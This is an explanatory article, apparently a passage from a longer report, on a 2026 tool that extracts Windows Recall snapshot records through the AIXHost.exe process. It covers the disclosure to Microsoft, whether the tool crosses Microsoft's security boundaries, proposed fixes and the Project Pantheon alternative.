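He also said that without any Windows Hello sign-in, a program could fetch the most recent screenshot, read some of the metadata, and delete the entire record. The screenshot is of little extra use to a thief, since malware can usually capture the screen itself. iTnews points out that deletion could hamper an investigation, because a Recall record might show what happened on the computer during a break-in. Although malware can generally delete a user's files anyway, it is odd that Recall requires a sign-in to view an old snapshot but not to delete them all.

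Kevin Beaumont had published a similar finding before the tool came out. On 11 March 2026 he wrote on Mastodon, "Yep, you can just read the database as a user process." He added that the database held undisclosed fields for tracking the user's activity, and that no security software had raised an alert. In the post, he didn't explain his method or say whether he had signed in to Recall first. The post supports the claim that code running as the same user can access the data, but it does not confirm the details of Hagenah's route through AIXHost.exe.

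### Disclosure and publication

Hagenah reported his findings to Microsoft's Security Response Center on 6 March 2026, with the full source code and instructions for reproducing them. Microsoft opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April. The case was open for 19 days, although press reports describe a month of review.

He then published the tool and announced it on LinkedIn. The day is uncertain, but his post mentioned that Microsoft had closed the case, so he wrote it no earlier than 3 April. OECD's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, described the tool on 15 April, a day before CSO Online's report.

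Hagenah told CSO Online that he published the code to give security teams and the makers of monitoring software "a valuable head start" in learning to detect the technique before criminals worked it out. Defenders could have used his Chrome tool in the same way, but malware sellers still built it into their products. His argument is somewhat stronger for the Recall code, because Microsoft had already decided not to treat his report as a vulnerability, and waiting longer would probably not have produced a patch. But people now had real Recall records on their computers, which they did not in June 2024.

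GeekWire reports that Hagenah is withholding details of some other flaws until Microsoft fixes them. It also claims that malicious hackers have already written code to steal Recall's screenshots, but it doesn't name any such malware. Hagenah was more cautious that month. He told CSO Online that the need for a Copilot+ PC and the user's consent limited the scale of the problem, but that surveillance of chosen targets was "absolutely realistic".

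### Did the tool cross a security boundary?

Microsoft told Ars Technica that Hagenah had not demonstrated "a bypass of a security boundary or unauthorized access to data". Both claims depend on how Microsoft defines "security boundary" and "unauthorized access".

Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses to decide whether to patch a flaw in Windows. It asks whether the flaw violates "the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature", and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a fix or guidance. Otherwise it considers the problem for a later version of Windows, although it can make exceptions. Four entries in the criteria bear on Recall:

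| Protection | What Microsoft wants it to prevent | Does Microsoft intend to patch flaws in it? | How it applies to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process boundary | An unauthorized program reading or altering another program's data | Yes | Windows normally lets programs under one account do this |
| VBS boundary | Outside code reading an enclave's data, unless the enclave explicitly shares it | Yes | Recall's enclave shares the data after sign-in |
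| Windows Hello | An attacker faking, phishing or breaking the sign-in to impersonate the user | Yes | The real user signs in, perhaps at a prompt the tool provoked |
| Protected Process Light | An ordinary program reaching into a protected process | Not by default | AIXHost.exe does not have this protection |

Microsoft's position depends largely on what "unauthorized" means. Because Windows mostly grants permission by account, malware that the user never knowingly installed counts as authorized once it runs under their account. One reader defended Microsoft on these grounds in the Slashdot discussion and contrasted Windows with Android, where data belongs to an app and other apps can seldom access it. Microsoft is using the word consistently, though most people would not call malware authorized to read their messages.

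The criteria favour Microsoft, though it could still fix the problem. Hagenah's best argument under them might rest on the Windows Hello entry, because a program that provokes a sign-in for its own purposes gets the user to approve something they did not ask for, which is a lot like phishing. But the attacker never obtains the user's PIN or fingerprint, and the user really is signing in to Recall. The tool can also work without deceiving anyone, by waiting for an ordinary sign-in.

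### Did Recall work as Microsoft had described it?

When Microsoft closed the case, it told Hagenah that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". That is partly fair, because Microsoft had stated in its 2024 post that the Recall interface ran outside the enclave and that the design treated it as "untrusted".

But Microsoft wrote in the same post that the only information to leave the enclave is "what is requested by the user when actively using Recall". Someone who opens Recall to find one web page has not requested months of snapshots, and TotalRecall Reloaded can take all of them. Microsoft also wrote that snapshots are available only after the user authenticates with Windows Hello. This is also wrong if Hagenah is right that a program can fetch the latest screenshot without a sign-in. Microsoft's statement to Ars Technica did not specifically address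 that finding.

The design is also inconsistent. Microsoft made the Snapshot Service a protected process, evidently because it thought decrypted data needed protection after leaving the enclave. But the data then moves to AIXHost.exe, which has no such protection, so an attacker will naturally target that process instead.

### The timeout and the "ride along" claim

Microsoft's remaining defence was that the timeout and the anti-hammering protection "limit the impact of malicious queries". Hagenah disputes this, writing that when someone uses Recall normally, his tool "silently holds the door open behind you" and then extracts everything Recall has captured. If so, the timeout does not end the tool's access, which fits Ars Technica's report that collection can continue after the user closes Recall.

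Neither CSO Online nor iTnews reports how long a full extraction takes. A limit on requests could make copying a large record slow even if the timeout fails, so it would be useful to run Hagenah's tool against a record several months old and publish the extraction time and the number of snapshots.

The redesign makes theft harder. With the preview, a thief could copy the record immediately, even if the victim never opened Recall. Malware now has to wait for a sign-in or trigger one, which gives security software more time to detect it. This hinders the many infostealers that copy what they can find and leave.

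The timeout is a much smaller obstacle for malware that stays on the computer, which is the kind Microsoft meant by "latent" malware. Even a perfect timeout would only make such a program wait until the user next opened Recall. Microsoft wrote "restricts" and did not promise to prevent the attack, so its sentence is defensible if read narrowly, but a customer deciding whether to turn Recall on would probably have taken it to mean more.

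### Could the malware just take its own screenshots?

None of this matters much for new activity, because malware running under the user's account can already take screenshots. Once it is running, it can capture most of what Recall captures, without waiting for a sign-in.

As with the preview, Recall adds a searchable record of the user's past activity to what a thief could steal. On a computer with a 256-gigabyte disk, the default allowance of 25 gigabytes would hold more than 40,000 images at the file sizes that Ars Technica's Andrew Cunningham found in 2024. Malware that took one screenshot a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly three months to collect as many.

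The reply is weaker for people who keep only a short history, because a user who regularly deletes all but the last few days of snapshots exposes little more than malware would collect anyway by running for a few days. For someone who lets snapshots build up, Hagenah is right that the extra loss could be very large.

### What a fix would involve

Hagenah proposed a short-term fix and a more lasting one. The short-term fix was to give AIXHost.exe stronger process protection and code integrity checks. He called this "fairly straightforward" and said it would block the technique he had demonstrated. However, Microsoft classes Protected Process Light as defence in depth, an extra layer that it does not promise to patch. If someone bypassed the new protection, Microsoft could again reply that they had crossed no security boundary.

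For a lasting fix, he suggested either drawing the timeline inside a protected process or using a "compositing model", in which a trusted part of the system would display the snapshot without giving AIXHost.exe the raw data. Malware might still capture a snapshot while it was on screen, but it could no longer collect the whole record from the display process. Copying text from a snapshot would still require releasing some data, so Microsoft would need to control those requests separately.

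PC Gamer is more pessimistic and argues that a full fix would probably mean overhauling the foundations of Windows. A general rule to stop programs under one account from interfering with each other would require that, and it would break a lot of legitimate software. Recall needs much less, because Windows already has protected processes and Microsoft uses one for the Snapshot Service.

Microsoft has not committed to either fix, and Tech Brew reported in April that no fix appeared to be coming. Hagenah's objections are about how Windows handles decrypted data, so a better AI model for making the snapshots searchable would not resolve them.

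### Where Recall stands now

Recall is still available, and users still have to turn it on. Microsoft's support page *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* still labels it a preview, and Microsoft still limits it to Copilot+ PCs. That brand is disappearing. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*, reported in September that Microsoft had not used the name to market its latest Surface Pro and Surface Laptop. Dropping the name suggests that Microsoft no longer expects features like Recall to sell PCs.

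When GeekWire asked about Recall's future in April, Microsoft pointed to two old blog posts, one of them the security post from September 2024.

In October 2026 several outlets reported that Microsoft was testing a different kind of AI memory, codenamed Project Pantheon. The website Windows Latest had found it in Microsoft's online store as an unlisted app called Context Vault. The app saves only what the user chooses, such as a web page, a file, a screenshot or a recording. The user can then search the collection, ask questions about it or have AI summarise it. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* notes that users would have to install it themselves, whereas Recall is built into Windows.

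This would avoid much of the trouble with Recall, since a thief could take only what the user had decided to keep. But it would be less useful for Recall's original purpose, finding things that nobody thought to save. It also has risks that Recall doesn't. The test version relies on AI models in the cloud and lets other companies' AI tools read the collection, as Frischholz explains in *Ohne Datenschutz-Desaster?*. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, writes that Microsoft has considered encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app, but has not confirmed any of them for a public release. Permissions for each app would be the most relevant to Hagenah's criticism, provided that malware could not use an approved app's permissions.

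Microsoft has not announced Pantheon, and Huculak found no evidence that it will replace Recall. There is also no sign that Hagenah's 2026 test prompted Pantheon. Reports that Microsoft was rethinking Recall appeared in January, more than a month before he sent in his findings, and Huculak's sources said the reason was that Recall had failed to deliver the experience Microsoft intended.
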